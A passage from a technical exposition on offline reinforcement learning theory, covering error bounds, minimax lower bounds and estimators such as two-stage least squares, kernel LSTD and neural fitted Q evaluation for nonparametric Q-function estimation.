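‖Δ‖ ≤ √(p_max/p_min) · [(1 + γ + … + γ^(m−1))‖e‖ + γ^m‖Δ‖].

As m grows, γ^m goes to 0 and the last term vanishes. The sum of powers of γ approaches 1/(1 − γ), which proves the theorem.

The bound on P^k is the same for every k because no density exceeds p_max. P can enlarge a function once, by moving weight from common cells to rare ones, but it cannot keep enlarging it at every step. The discount factor therefore makes the sum converge.

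For the machine, probabilities replace densities. The rarest cell has 1% of the data and no probability exceeds 1, so the theorem's factor is √100 × 10 = 100. Suppose a candidate has a Bellman error of 1 for servicing a good machine and 0 elsewhere. The L2 size of this Bellman error is only 0.1, but the candidate's values are too high by 8.1 to 10 in all four cells. Their L2 error is 8.2, which is close to the theorem's maximum of 10.

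Wang, Qi and Wong (2021), in *Projected State-action Balancing Weights for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found the exact condition for an L2 bound of this kind. They average a function f over the target policy's discounted visits from each starting state and action. They define χ as the largest mean square this average can have under the data distribution when f itself has mean square 1. The L2 error is at most √χ/(1 − γ) times the Bellman error, and this is the smallest factor that guarantees the bound. No finite factor exists if χ is infinite.

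They also show that χ is at most the largest ratio of the density of the target policy's discounted visits to the density of the data, if those visits start from randomly chosen records. For the machine, 82% of such visits fall in the cell with 1% of the data, so the ratio is 82 and the bound on the L2 error in the example falls from 10 to 9.1. Wang and colleagues' result gives the same factor as Theorem 1 under Chen and Qi's density assumptions. It can also apply when those assumptions fail, because it does not require a bounded transition density.

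### What the density assumptions exclude

The second assumption rules out some common cases. If the next state is an exact function of the current state and action, as in many simulators, its distribution has no density. The next action's distribution also has no density if actions are continuous and the target policy is deterministic.

Suppose the state is a number between 0 and 1 that halves at every step, with only one action and no rewards, so the true Q-function is 0. The data are single transitions from starting points spread evenly over the interval. With γ = 0.9, the function f(s) = s^(−0.152) satisfies the Bellman equation exactly, because halving s multiplies f by 2^0.152, which is 1/0.9, so γf(s/2) = f(s). Yet its L2 error as an estimate of the true Q-function is 1.2.

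This candidate is infinite at s = 0, so a bound on the size of Q would exclude it, but capping it at 8.2 changes it only for s below about one millionth. The capped version has almost the same L2 error, and the L2 size of its Bellman error is about 0.001. An estimator that checks only this L2 size would not easily detect the problem. The sup-norm bound still holds because the Bellman error reaches 0.82 near s = 0, but few records start there.

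Controllers often behave like this example. They are designed to bring a system to a set point and keep it there, so the target policy's visits concentrate in a small region that the data may barely cover. Random disturbances spread the visits out and keep the density finite, but p_max can still be large when the disturbances are small.

### Earlier conditions on the discount factor

Before Theorem 1, results on the L2 error of Q-functions generally required γ to be small or the two policies to be very similar. Uehara, Imaizumi and colleagues (2021), in *Finite Sample Analysis of Minimax Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use two constants. C_η is the largest ratio between the target and behaviour policies' probabilities for an action, and C_m is the largest ratio between the density of next states and that of current states in the data. They prove that

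(1 − γ√(C_m C_η)) ‖Δ‖ ≤ ‖e‖.

The proof is similar to the sup-norm one, except that P may enlarge a function by a factor of up to √(C_m C_η) in a single step. The inequality is informative only when γ√(C_m C_η) is below 1. For the machine, C_m is 1 and C_η is 10, so γ would have to be below 0.32, which gives an effective horizon of less than a day and a half. At γ = 0.9, the product C_m C_η could be at most 1.23.

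*Statistical Inference of the Value Function for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) imposes a similar condition on a matrix built from its basis functions. In effect, γP must shrink every function that the sieve can represent, measured in L2 under the data distribution. The paper verifies this for stationary data when the target policy is deterministic and the behaviour policy follows it except on a fraction ε ≤ 1 − γ² of steps, where it chooses actions at random. This limit is 19% of steps at γ = 0.9, but only 2% at γ = 0.99. Wang and colleagues point out that users often want γ close to 1 and may not know in advance how much the policies differ.

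Theorem 1 removes these restrictions by bounding the enlargement over all k steps together. At worst, the machine's target policy puts all of its probability after k steps on a cell that holds 1% of the data, so the enlargement never exceeds √100 = 10, however large k is. Bounding each step separately would allow an enlargement of √10 after one step, 10 after two and 100 after four, and γ^k shrinks too slowly to offset that growth. Chen and Qi conclude that the L2 convergence rates in both earlier papers remain valid without the restriction on γ, given their density assumptions.

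Without those assumptions, a restriction on γ may be unavoidable. In the halving example, C_η is 1 and C_m is 2, because the next states occupy half the interval at twice the density. Uehara and colleagues' condition is then γ < 1/√2, or about 0.71. For any γ above this value, the false solution s^(−log₂(1/γ)) has a finite L2 norm and satisfies the Bellman equation exactly, so their condition gives the correct threshold in this case. Theorem 1 can cover every γ below 1 because the transition density is bounded, which prevents the target policy from concentrating its visits further at each step.

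### The same exponent with a larger constant

It remains to connect Theorem 1 with the measure of ill-posedness τ. The denominator of τ is the L2 size of Q − γPQ, and the theorem shows that this is at least (1 − γ)√(p_min/p_max) times the size of Q. The numerator, Q(s, a) − γV(s′), is at most a constant times √(1 + γ²p_max/p_min) times the size of Q, because the density of next states is bounded as well. Dividing one by the other, Chen and Qi find that τ is at most of order

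√(p_max/p_min) · √(1 + γ²p_max/p_min) / (1 − γ).

This expression does not depend on n or the number of basis functions J, so τ_J stays below a fixed number for the Bellman equation. In a typical instrumental variables problem, τ_J grows with J, so adding basis functions to reduce the bias also amplifies the noise. For the Bellman equation, the noise term is still of order √(J log J/n), the best J grows with n exactly as in regression, and the exponent is again p/(2p+d). Setting β = 0 in Chen and Christensen's rate for mildly ill-posed problems gives the same answer, including the logarithm for sup-norm error.

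The discount factor and the mismatch between the policies affect the constant instead, which can be large. With γ = 0.9 and p_max/p_min = 4, Theorem 1 bounds the L2 error by 20 times the Bellman error. To guarantee a given L2 error in the Q-function, an estimator must therefore make the Bellman error 20 times smaller. If the Bellman error falls at the regression rate, this takes 20^(2+d/p) times as many transitions as a constant of 1 would. For p = 2, that is 8,000 times as many with two coordinates and more than a billion times as many with ten. The ratio p_max/p_min also usually grows with the number of coordinates. These figures come from the bound, and a particular problem may need far fewer transitions.

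## The minimax lower bound for Q-functions

Chen and Qi proved what are, to their knowledge, the first lower bounds for nonparametric Q-function estimation. The bounds match Stone's rates for regression. Because the Bellman equation is well-posed, estimating a Q-function need not be slower than regression. The bounds show that its rate cannot have a better exponent either, even though the equation provides information that ordinary regression lacks. It links the value of each state and action to the values that follow it, so a record from one region gives some information about others.

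### The two theorems

Chen and Qi's Theorem 2 concerns sup-norm error. Let Q range over the Hölder class with smoothness p and bound L. There are positive constants c and c′ such that, for all large n and every estimator Q̂, some Q-function in the class satisfies

P( ‖Q̂ − Q‖∞ ≥ c (log n/n)^(p/(2p+d)) ) ≥ c′.

Theorem 3 is the analogous result for L2 error. It uses the corresponding Sobolev class instead of the Hölder class, and the lower bound on the error becomes c·n^(−p/(2p+d)). If the error is at least c times the rate with probability at least c′, then the expected error is at least c·c′ times the rate, so both theorems bound the minimax risk from below.

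Both theorems also cover derivatives of the Q-function, for which the lower bounds again match Stone's rates. Chen and Qi suggest that results on derivatives may help in analysing actor-critic algorithms, some of which improve a policy by moving its actions in the direction that increases the estimated Q-function.

The theorems assume that transitions are independent, that the error term U in the Bellman equation has variance at least σ² > 0 at every state and action, and that the densities satisfy the bounds p_min and p_max from Theorem 1.

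### Hiding bumps in a Q-function

The proof constructs many decision processes whose Q-functions are far apart but whose data look almost the same. An estimator that was accurate on all of them could identify which process generated the data, but the proof shows that the data do not contain enough information to do this.

We start with any Q-function Q₀ well inside the class, such as Q₀ = 0. We divide the unit cube of states and actions into 2^(jd) cells of side 2^(−j) and put a smooth bump of height a·2^(−jp) in each, where a is a small constant. Each differentiation of a bump of width 2^(−j) multiplies its size by about 2^j, so its k-th derivative has size about a·2^(−j(p−k)). For k up to p, this is at most a constant times a, so the bumps satisfy the smoothness limit however narrow they are. Chen and Qi use wavelets as the bumps. Each wavelet spreads over several cells, so only a fixed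 fraction of 2^(jd) wavelets fit without overlapping. We ignore that fraction below and write M = 2^(jd) for the number of bumps.

Each bump can be on or off, so there are 2^M possible Q-functions. Write Q_θ for the one with switch setting θ. Each needs a decision process that produces it. Chen and Qi keep the transitions fixed and choose the mean reward that makes the Bellman equation hold:

r_θ = Q_θ − γPQ_θ.

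As before, P averages over the next state and action. Switching on a bump raises the mean reward there by the bump's height and slightly lowers it wherever the next step might land on the bump.

Two settings that differ in one switch give nearly the same Q-function, so mistaking one for the other causes only a small error. The proof therefore keeps a set of settings in which every pair differs in many switches, and the Varshamov–Gilbert lemma guarantees that a large enough set exists. *Offline Deep Q\* Estimation with Diffusion Models* (Chen, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the lemma in which M switches give at least e^(M/8) settings, any two of which differ in at least M/4 switches. With 80 switches, that is more than 22,000 settings, each differing from every other in at least 20 switches.

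The squared L2 size of one bump is about its squared height times its volume, or a²·2^(−j(2p+d)). Multiplying by M/4 and taking the square root shows that any two of the chosen Q-functions are at least about (a/2)·2^(−jp) apart in L2, which is half the height of a bump.

The next step measures how similar the data distributions are, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For two distributions, this is the average, under the first, of the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities for the data. It is 0 when the distributions are identical, and it adds up over independent records. With Gaussian reward noise of variance σ², a record at (s, a) contributes (r_θ(s, a) − r₀(s, a))²/(2σ²), where r₀ is the mean reward belonging to Q₀. The next states contribute nothing because every process has the same transitions.

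Since P enlarges the L2 size of a function by at most √(p_max/p_min), the change in mean reward is at most 1 + γ√(p_max/p_min) times the change in the Q-function. That change is at most a·2^(−jp) everywhere. For n records,

divergence ≤ C·a²·n·2^(−2jp), where C = (1 + γ√(p_max/p_min))²/(2σ²).

By Fano's inequality, if N candidates have an average divergence from a common reference of at most (log N)/16, then any rule for guessing the true candidate fails on at least one of them with probability at least 15/16 − (log 2)/(log N). Here log N is at least M/8, so with 1,000 bumps this probability is at least 0.93. An estimate with an error below half the smallest gap between the candidates' Q-functions would identify the true candidate. Every estimator therefore has an error of at least half that gap on some candidate, with the same lower bound on the probability. Chen and Qi finish their proof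 with a related theorem of Tsybakov, which gives the same rate.

It remains to choose j. Fano's inequality requires C·a²·n·2^(−2jp) to be at most 2^(jd)/128. If a is small enough, this holds when

n·2^(−2jp) = 2^(jd), or 2^j = n^(1/(2p+d)).

The gap between candidates is then of order 2^(−jp) = n^(−p/(2p+d)), which proves the theorem. For derivatives of order m, the gap is larger by a factor of 2^(jm), which gives the rate n^(−(p − m)/(2p+d)).

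The proof uses an upper bound on how much a change in the Q-function alters the mean rewards. Theorem 1 gives the corresponding lower bound. In an ill-posed problem, narrow bumps in the Q-function would barely affect the data, so taller bumps could go undetected and the minimax error would be larger.

The hardest Q-function changes with n, since the bumps become narrower as data accumulate, so the error for one fixed Q-function may fall faster.

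### The number of hiding places

The dimension d enters the proof through the number of cells. The table compares two and ten dimensions, using cells of side 1/4 for both. It assumes a million evenly spread records and sets p, the standard deviation of the noise and the other constants to 1.

| | d = 2 | d = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Cells of side 1/4 | 16 | 1,048,576 |
| Records per cell | 62,500 | about 1 |
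| Noise in a cell's mean | 0.004 | about 1 |
| Height of a bump | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The bumps have height 0.25 in both cases. In two dimensions, the data reveal all 16 switches almost without error, so bumps must be much smaller to stay hidden. The two sides balance at about 1,000 cells, with bumps of height 0.03 and 1,000 records each. In ten dimensions, a single record gives little evidence of whether a bump is present, and there are more than a million bumps to check. The two sides balance at about 100,000 cells, as in regression, with bumps of height 0.32. Increasing p lowers the bumps at a given width but does not reduce the number of possible locations.

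These figures leave out the constant c, whose value does not appear in either proof. Chen, Jiao and colleagues place the centres of their bumps at least two widths apart, so they use only about one in every 2^d cells, or one in 1,024 when d = 10. A tighter arrangement would use more cells, but c can still shrink quickly as d grows.

### One bump at a time

In the ten-dimensional example, missing one bump out of 100,000 causes a sup-norm error of 0.32 but an L2 error of only about 0.001. Because one missed bump is enough to make the sup-norm error large, Chen and Qi's sup-norm proof compares Q₀ with M alternatives that each have exactly one bump switched on.

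This changes both sides of the balance. There are now only about M candidates instead of e^(M/8), so the logarithm of their number is of order log n instead of 2^(jd). The data for two candidates also differ much less, because only about n·2^(−jd) records fall on any one bump. The divergence is of order n·2^(−j(2p+d)), and setting it equal to log n gives

2^j = (n/log n)^(1/(2p+d)).

The height of the bump, 2^(−jp), is then (log n/n)^(p/(2p+d)), as in Theorem 2.

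The logarithm appears for the same reason as in regression. Among 100,000 cell averages that contain only noise, the largest is usually more than four standard deviations above zero, so a real bump has to be about that tall to stand out.

### Where the difficulty lies

Chen and Qi's hard problems all have the same transition density, which the proof gives to the estimator, so the entire difficulty comes from estimating the mean reward. The lower bound still holds when the transition density is unknown, because an estimator that has to learn it can do no better than one that is given it.

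With P known, the Q-function is r + γPr + γ²P²r + …. Every term after the first is an average of r, and averages are easier to estimate than r itself because local errors partly cancel. When the next state has the same distribution after every state and action, all the later terms are constants, and the Q-function is the mean reward plus a constant. *Minimax Optimal Q Learning with Nearest Neighbors* (2023) uses this case to give a short proof of the lower bound for the optimal Q-function, which is the Q-function of the best possible policy. Estimating it becomes nonparametric regression, so the known sup-norm lower bound for regression applies, with p = 1.

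These hard problems are essentially regression problems, so the lower bound captures little of the effect of long horizons. Setting γ = 0 gives the same exponent, and Chen and Qi's proof does not make the bound grow as γ approaches 1. Their sup-norm upper bound, by contrast, has a constant of order (1 − γ)^(−3), which is 1,000 at γ = 0.9. The nearest-neighbour paper leaves open whether its dependence on 1/(1 − γ) is the best possible. The lower bound also does not grow with the mismatch between the policies. A larger p_max/p_min increases C, so the proof must use lower bumps, which weakens the bound.

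Two technical questions about the hard problems have since been answered. Chen and Qi's setting has bounded rewards, but their hard problems have Gaussian ones. One might also ask whether assuming smooth transition and reward densities, instead of only a smooth Q-function, would allow a faster rate. Chen, Jiao and colleagues prove the L2 lower bound for the optimal Q-function with rewards between 0 and a fixed maximum, and with transition and reward densities of smoothness p. Their next state is uniformly distributed whatever the state and action. With rewards between 0 and 1, a change of b in the mean reward tilts a uniform reward density to

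1 + 12b(x − 1/2), for x between 0 and 1.

For b = 0.05, the density rises from 0.7 to 1.3, and each record contributes at most 12b² = 0.03 to the divergence. The rest of the proof follows the steps above and gives the same exponent, p/(2p+d). The proof also works for a fixed target policy if one replaces the maximum over next actions with an average over the policy's actions.

Their own estimator does not reach this bound for a given total number of records. It first estimates the density of the next state, which is a function of the current state, the action and the next state. For the robot arm, with 12 state and 6 action coordinates and p = 2, the lower bound on the error falls as n^(−1/11), while their upper bound falls as n^(−1/17), ignoring logarithmic factors. Chen, Jiao and colleagues attribute the difference to the density estimation, which other estimators may not need.

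### Known rewards and unknown transitions

In many applications the reward is a formula that the user wrote. Chen, Jiao and colleagues test their method on intensive-care records of patients with sepsis, where the reward is minus the patient's organ-failure score in the next four-hour window. That score is one of the recorded state coordinates, so the reward is an exact function of the next state, and the only unknown is how treatment affects that state. Chen and Qi's hard problems cannot arise here, because two processes with the same transitions also have the same mean rewards.

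Duan, Wang and Wainwright (2021), in *Optimal policy evaluation using kernel-based temporal difference methods*, prove a lower bound for estimating a fixed policy's value function V(s), which is the Q-function averaged over the policy's actions. The estimator is given the reward function and n independent pairs of a state and its successor, with the first state drawn from the policy's own long-run distribution. The behaviour and target policies are therefore the same.

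In their hard problems the state is a number between 0 and 1. The reward is 1 in the left half and −1 in the right half. Each half contains K equal intervals, and every interval on the left has a partner on the right. At each step the process crosses to the partner interval with probability q and otherwise stays in its current interval, landing at a random point in either case. The value in the left interval is

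V = 1/(1 − γ + 2γq).

Small changes to q that vary across pairs of intervals replace the bumps. An estimator has to estimate each pair's crossing probability from the few records in that pair.

The horizon matters here. In the first of the two families, q is near 3(1 − γ)/γ. With γ = 0.9, q is about 1/3 and the value is about 1.43, so raising q by 0.01 lowers the value by about 0.04. With γ = 0.99, q is about 0.03 and the value is about 14.3, and the same increase in q lowers the value by about 3.2.

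Duan and colleagues measure smoothness by writing functions as weighted sums of fixed basis functions. If the k-th weight is at most of order k^(−α), the best L2 error in this family falls as n^(−α/(2α+1)). Sobolev smoothness p in d coordinates corresponds to α = p/d, which gives the familiar exponent p/(2p+d).

The squared error also grows with the effective horizon H = 1/(1 − γ), as H^((6α+2)/(2α+1)). For α = 1 this is H^(8/3), compared with H³ for models with a fixed number of parameters. Duan and colleagues describe the nonparametric dependence as milder, which is true when n is fixed. But the number of records needed for a fixed error grows as H^(3+1/α), faster than the H³ of the parametric case. Going from γ = 0.9 to γ = 0.99 takes 10,000 times as many records when α = 1, compared with 1,000 times as many in a parametric model.

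The second family is easier because its values stay bounded as γ approaches 1. For α = 1, its squared error grows only as H^(4/3). A long horizon therefore does not always cause a large error, and the worst-case power of H can overstate how fast the error grows in a particular application.

The match with Chen and Qi's setting is only approximate. The theory requires α > 1/2, or p > d/2, so the robot arm, with 18 coordinates, would need a smoothness above 9. The hard value functions are step functions on a line rather than smooth functions on a d-dimensional cube. The next state also always lands in one of two intervals of width 1/(2K), so its density grows in proportion to K, which increases with n. This violates the upper bound p_max in Theorem 1. Duan and colleagues do not need that bound, because averaging over the next state cannot increase the L2 error under the policy's long-run distribution.

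A small change to the bump construction gives a lower bound with known rewards and bounded transition densities. The reward is the first state coordinate, which lies between 0 and 1. The next state is uniform except that its first coordinate falls in the upper half of its range with probability (1 + f(s, a))/2, where f is a sum of bumps that are on or off as before. Each transition then gives as much information about f as one toss of a slightly biased coin.

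The average value is about 1/2 higher in the upper half than in the lower half, so a bump in f changes the Q-function by about γ/4 times the bump's height. Each record contributes at most f(s, a)² to the divergence. Up to constants, the gaps between candidates and the divergence are the same as in the original proof, so balancing them again gives n^(−p/(2p+d)). The transition density stays between 1/2 and 3/2 as long as the bumps are no taller than 1/2. The rate for d coordinates still applies even when the rewards are known exactly.

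This construction needs a transition density that is no smoother in s and a than the Q-function. If the reward is known and is less smooth than the transitions, the estimator has to learn only γPQ, which is as smooth as the transitions. With d = 10, a reward of smoothness 1 and transitions of smoothness 4, the lower bound from this construction falls as n^(−2/9) instead of n^(−1/12). Knowing the reward could then be a large advantage, but this cannot be deduced from Chen and Qi's theorem, in which the reward is always unknown.

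### Independence, noise and coverage

Real logs usually consist of long trajectories, whose successive transitions are dependent. The lower bound can still be proved for such data. In the problems that Chen, Jiao and colleagues use, the next state is uniform whatever came before, so the states along a single trajectory are independent. If the behaviour policy also chooses actions uniformly, the divergence calculation is unchanged.

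Dependence could still make other problems harder. *Policy evaluation from a single path* (2022) studies this for kernel estimates of the value function. It measures dependence by the mixing time, which is roughly the number of steps until the state no longer depends on the starting point. If the function class contains the true value function and n is large enough, the leading term of the error bound does not depend on the mixing time, so a single trajectory of n transitions is about as useful as n independent transitions. If the class does not contain the true value function, the bound includes an extra noise term that grows with the square root of the mixing time or of the horizon, whichever is larger.

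The noise condition matters more. In the Gaussian construction, the unavoidable L2 error is proportional to σ^(2p/(2p+d)), which goes to 0 with σ, but slowly in high dimension. With p = 1 and d = 10, halving σ lowers the bound by only 11%. In the biased-coin example, observing rewards exactly doesn't change the bound because the randomness is in the transitions. If both rewards and transitions are deterministic, neither construction applies, and the rate to compare against is the noiseless regression rate n^(−p/d).

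The lower bound assumes that the data density is at least p_min, which excludes problems where the data miss part of the space. In those problems, the error in the missing region may not shrink at all. The assumption makes the bound more informative because the bound then shows that the rate is unavoidable even when the data cover every state and action.

The bound does not apply to the policy value. Chen and Qi's wavelets take positive and negative values that average to zero over the cube, so adding thousands of them can change the Q-function considerably while barely changing its average over starting states and actions.

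## Estimators that attain the rate, and how neural-network bounds compare

Chen and Qi also found an estimator that attains the lower bound for L2 error, so only the bound's constant can be improved. They use sieve two-stage least squares, a standard method for instrumental variables regression, to estimate the Q-function by solving one system of linear equations. Many users prefer FQE with neural networks, but its published bounds are weaker or need stronger assumptions.

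### Two-stage least squares

We choose J basis functions ψ₁, …, ψ_J of the state and action, such as splines, and write the candidate Q-function as c₁ψ₁ + … + c_Jψ_J. We then estimate the J coefficients from the data.

For every record and every basis function, we compute the temporal difference

ψ_j(s, a) − γψ̄_j(s′),

where ψ̄_j(s′) is ψ_j averaged over the target policy's actions in the next state. These numbers form a matrix Γ with n rows and J columns. With the rewards in a column R, the Bellman equation becomes R = Γc + U, apart from the error of approximating the Q-function by J functions.

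Regressing R directly on Γ gives the wrong answer because the next state is correlated with U. The estimator therefore first averages out the next state using K ≥ J instruments, which are functions of the current state and action. Their values form a matrix B.

1. Regress R and every column of Γ on B, and keep the fitted values.
2. Regress the fitted rewards on the fitted columns of Γ. The result is the vector of coefficients ĉ.

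In matrix form, with Π = B(BᵀB)⁻¹Bᵀ,

ĉ = (ΓᵀΠΓ)⁻¹ΓᵀΠR.

This choice minimises the length of Π(R − Γc), which is the part of the Bellman error that the instruments can detect.

In the earlier example, a start state led with equal probability to a state with reward 10 or a state with reward 0, and direct least squares gave those two states values of 7.8 and 2.2. Suppose the indicators of the three states serve as both the basis functions and the instruments. A record from the start state has temporal differences (1, −0.9, 0) or (1, 0, −0.9), depending on the next state. Stage one replaces both with their average, (1, −0.45, −0.45). Stage two then gives the correct values, which are 10 and 0 for the later states and 0.45 × 10 = 4.5 for the start.

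If the instruments are the same functions as the basis, there are as many equations as unknowns, and the estimator can make the projected error exactly zero. Writing Ψ for the matrix of values ψ_j(s, a), we get

Ψᵀ(R − Γĉ) = 0, or ĉ = (ΨᵀΓ)⁻¹ΨᵀR.

This is least-squares temporal difference learning (LSTD), which Bradtke and Barto developed for a fixed number of features. If FQE with the same basis functions converges, it reaches the same solution, because a round of regression leaves the coefficients unchanged only if they satisfy this equation. LSTD solves the equation directly, so it doesn't depend on the rounds converging.

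### Choosing the number of basis functions

Chen and Qi's Theorem 5 bounds the L2 error by a constant times

√(J/n) + J^(−p/d).

As in ordinary regression, the first term is noise and the second is bias. They are equal when

J = n^(d/(2p+d)),

and each is then n^(−p/(2p+d)), which matches the lower bound.

With a million records, p = 2 and all constants set to 1, the best J in two dimensions is 100, or ten functions per coordinate, and each term is 0.01. In ten dimensions the best J is about 19,300, or about 2.7 functions per coordinate, and each term is 0.14. Cubic splines need at least four functions per coordinate, so multiplying them together across ten coordinates gives at least 4^10, or 1,048,576, basis functions, and the model would have more coefficients than records.

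The formula for J also requires p, which users rarely know. If p is actually 1 in the two-dimensional example, J = 100 leaves a bias of 0.1, while J = 1,000 would make both terms about 0.03. In ordinary regression, users can compare values of J by how well the resulting estimates predict held-out readings. There are no readings of the Q-function, so a similar check has to use the Bellman error.

### Sup-norm error when d is large

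For sup-norm error, Chen and Qi prove that their estimator attains the optimal rate only when 2p is greater than d. With p = 2, this allows at most three coordinates.

The restriction comes from a limit on J. The sup-norm theorem requires J√(log J · log n/n) to stay bounded, which keeps the estimated matrices close to their expected values. J can therefore be no larger than about √n. The best J is about n^(d/(2p+d)), which is below √n only if d is below 2p. In the ten-dimensional example with a million records, the theorem allows J up to about 1,000, but the best value is nearly twenty times that.

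Their bound still holds for smaller values of J. Setting J near √n makes the bias the larger term and gives an error of about n^(−p/(2d)), ignoring logarithms. For p = 2 and d = 10, this is n^(−1/10), while the lower bound is n^(−1/7). Reducing the error tenfold would take 10^10 times as many transitions under the upper bound and 10^7 times as many under the lower bound.

The restriction is probably a limitation of the proof, since Stone's sup-norm rate for ordinary regression holds without it. The L2 theorem doesn't have it either, and for splines requires only that J be smaller than n by a logarithmic factor. The best J satisfies this for every p and d.

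### Using one long trajectory

Chen and Qi's upper bounds apply to long trajectories, provided that the process under the behaviour policy is stationary and exponentially β-mixing. The coefficient β_k measures how far the process up to some time is from being independent of the process at least k steps later. The assumption is that

β_k ≤ β₀ e^(−β₁k)

for some β₀ ≥ 0 and β₁ > 0. A trajectory of n transitions then gives the same rate as n independent transitions.

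This works because distant parts of the trajectory are almost independent. If β_k = e^(−k/10), for example, a gap of about 140 steps reduces β_k to one in a million. The gap needed grows only with log n, so dependence need not change the exponent in the error rate. Chen and Qi add that the same rates may hold when β_k falls as a power of k.

The machine from the first section easily meets the assumption, because its condition each morning depends only on whether the operator serviced it the day before. Medical records may not meet it if, for example, one state coordinate is a genetic variant. Each patient's record then contains only one value of that coordinate, however long the record is, so the number of patients matters as well as the number of transitions.

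### Kernels and the decay of eigenvalues

A sieve controls noise by limiting the number of basis functions. Duan and colleagues instead allow infinitely many and add a penalty to LSTD. Their method uses a kernel, a function k(x, z) that measures the similarity of two states and can be written as

k(x, z) = μ₁φ₁(x)φ₁(z) + μ₂φ₂(x)φ₂(z) + ….

The functions φ_j are uncorrelated under the distribution of the data and have mean square 1, and the eigenvalues μ_j decrease towards 0. The penalty pulls the estimate towards the known reward function, and is heavier on functions with small eigenvalues, which usually oscillate more. Finding the estimate requires solving only n linear equations, even though there are infinitely many basis functions, because the equations use the kernel's values only at the observed states.

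The error δ of this estimator comes from balancing two quantities:

Σ min(μ_j/δ², 1) ≈ nδ²,

with constants for the horizon and the noise left out. The left side is roughly the number of eigenvalues above δ², which is the number of basis functions whose coefficients matter at that accuracy. If μ_j = j^(−2α), this number is about δ^(−1/α), and solving for δ gives

δ = n^(−α/(2α+1)).

Setting α = p/d gives the minimax rate again, and the number of coefficients that matter is n^(d/(2p+d)), the same as the best J for a sieve. With a million records and α = 1, 100 coefficients matter and δ is 0.01, as for splines with p = 2 and d = 2. The dimension therefore affects the rate only through how fast the eigenvalues fall.

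Duan and colleagues checked the rate in simulations, averaging over 2,000 runs for each sample size. In theory, the mean squared error falls as n^(−2/3) for α = 1 and almost as 1/n when the eigenvalues fall exponentially, and the simulated errors closely followed both rates.

These results are on-policy, so the estimator faces no coverage problem, and they too require 2p > d.

### Bounds for neural networks

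*On Sample Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Deep ReLU Networks* (Nguyen-Tang, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) analyses FQE when each regression fits a sparse neural network, one whose weights are mostly zero. A network with N non-zero weights can approximate any function of smoothness p to within about N^(−p/d), which is about as well as splines do with J = N. Networks can also adapt to functions that are smooth in some places and spiky in others.

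Let H be the effective horizon, and let κ be the largest density ratio between the states and actions that any policy could reach and those in the data. For rewards scaled so that Q lies between 0 and 1, they prove that an error of ε in the policy value requires about

n = (H√κ/ε)^(2+2d/p)

transitions, ignoring logarithms. The error therefore falls as n^(−p/(2p+2d)), compared with the minimax rate of n^(−p/(2p+d)) for the Q-function. At p = 2 and d = 10, a tenfold reduction in error would take 10^12 times as many transitions instead of 10^7.

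The theorem also requires 2p > d, however, so it does not cover that example. When this condition holds, the factor by which the sample size must grow to cut the error tenfold is 10^(d/p) times larger under the theorem's bound than under the minimax rate, and this ratio is always below 100. For p = 6 and d = 10, the sample size must grow by a factor of about 215,000 under the bound and about 4,600 under the minimax rate.

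The difference appears to come from the proof. FQE normally uses the same records in every round, so the estimate Q_k depends on the records used in the next round's regression. The label r + γQ_k(s′, a′) then no longer has the mean given by the Bellman equation, and standard regression theory does not apply. Nguyen-Tang and colleagues solve this with a bound that holds for every function that could become a regression target.

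The proof of this bound approximates the set of possible targets with a finite list of functions. One step compares squared errors, so the list must be accurate to within ε², not ε. For functions of smoothness p, the logarithm of the list's length grows as η^(−d/p), where η is the list's accuracy. Setting η = ε² gives ε^(−2d/p), and controlling the noise multiplies this by ε^(−2), which gives the bound's exponent of 2 + 2d/p. An accuracy of ε would have given 2 + d/p, as in regression.

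Giving each round its own data removes the dependence. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2022) obtain the regression exponent for neural FQE this way in *Sample Complexity of Nonparametric Off-Policy Evaluation on Low-Dimensional Manifolds using Deep Networks*. They also report that the bound of Nguyen-Tang and colleagues improves to the same exponent when each record is used once. But splitting the data leaves each round with far fewer records. With γ = 0.9, the theorem of Nguyen-Tang and colleagues requires about 110 rounds to bring the error from stopping early down to 0.01, so a million records would leave only about 9,000 for each round.

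Van der Laan and Kallus give evidence that reusing data need not change the exponent. They prove a bound for a reweighted form of FQE that uses all its regression data in every round, and the statistical error in this bound falls as n^(−p/(2p+d)). Their theorem covers convex function classes, which exclude standard fixed-width networks, so the question remains open for neural FQE.

The bounds also concern different quantities.

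| Method | Quantity bounded | Exponent | Data | Smoothness required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage least squares (Chen and Qi) | Q-function, L2 | p/(2p+d) | mixing trajectories | p > 0 |
| Two-stage least squares (Chen and Qi) | Q-function, sup-norm | p/(2p+d), with a logarithm | mixing trajectories | 2p > d |
| Kernel LSTD (Duan and colleagues) | value function V(s), L2 | p/(2p+d) | on-policy, independent | 2p > d |
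| Neural FQE (Nguyen-Tang and colleagues) | policy value | p/(2p+2d) | independent, reused | 2p > d |
| Neural FQE (Ji and colleagues) | policy value | p/(2p+d), counting episodes | fresh for each step | p ≥ 1 |
| Reweighted FQE (van der Laan and Kallus) | Q-function, L2 under the target policy's visits | p/(2p+d) | independent, reused | 2p > d |

The smoothness conditions are for Hölder classes. The reweighted method requires 2p > d so that an integral in the definition of the statistical error is finite.

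Nguyen-Tang and colleagues bound the error in the policy value by first bounding the L2 error of the whole Q-function over starting states and the target policy's actions. The error in an average is never larger than the root mean squared error, so the same bound applies to the policy value. This argument leaves out cancellation between overestimates and underestimates, and the error in the policy value can often shrink much faster, at order n^(−1/2).

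### Bellman completeness

Both neural-network bounds also assume a form of Bellman completeness. A function class is Bellman complete if, for every function f in the class, r + γPf is also in the class. FQE needs some condition of this kind because each round fits a function to labels whose mean is r + γPQ_k. If that mean is not in the class, the regression returns the nearest function in the class, and the resulting errors can accumulate over the rounds.

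A standard two-state example shows how this can happen. There is one action and no reward, and both states lead to state 2, so the true Q-function is 0. Each candidate is a multiple of a single basis function, with value w in state 1 and 2w in state 2, so the class contains the true Q-function at w = 0.

With γ = 0.9, the labels are 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w in both states. No candidate has equal non-zero values in the two states, so the class is not complete. If half the records come from each state, least squares gives the next coefficient as

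w′ = (1 × 1.8w + 2 × 1.8w)/(1² + 2²) = 1.08w.

Any initial error grows by 8% per round, so after 100 rounds it is about 2,200 times as large. LSTD gives the correct answer, w = 0, but in this example it divides by a multiple of 5 − 6γ. Small amounts of noise can therefore cause large errors when γ is close to 5/6, where the divisor is zero.

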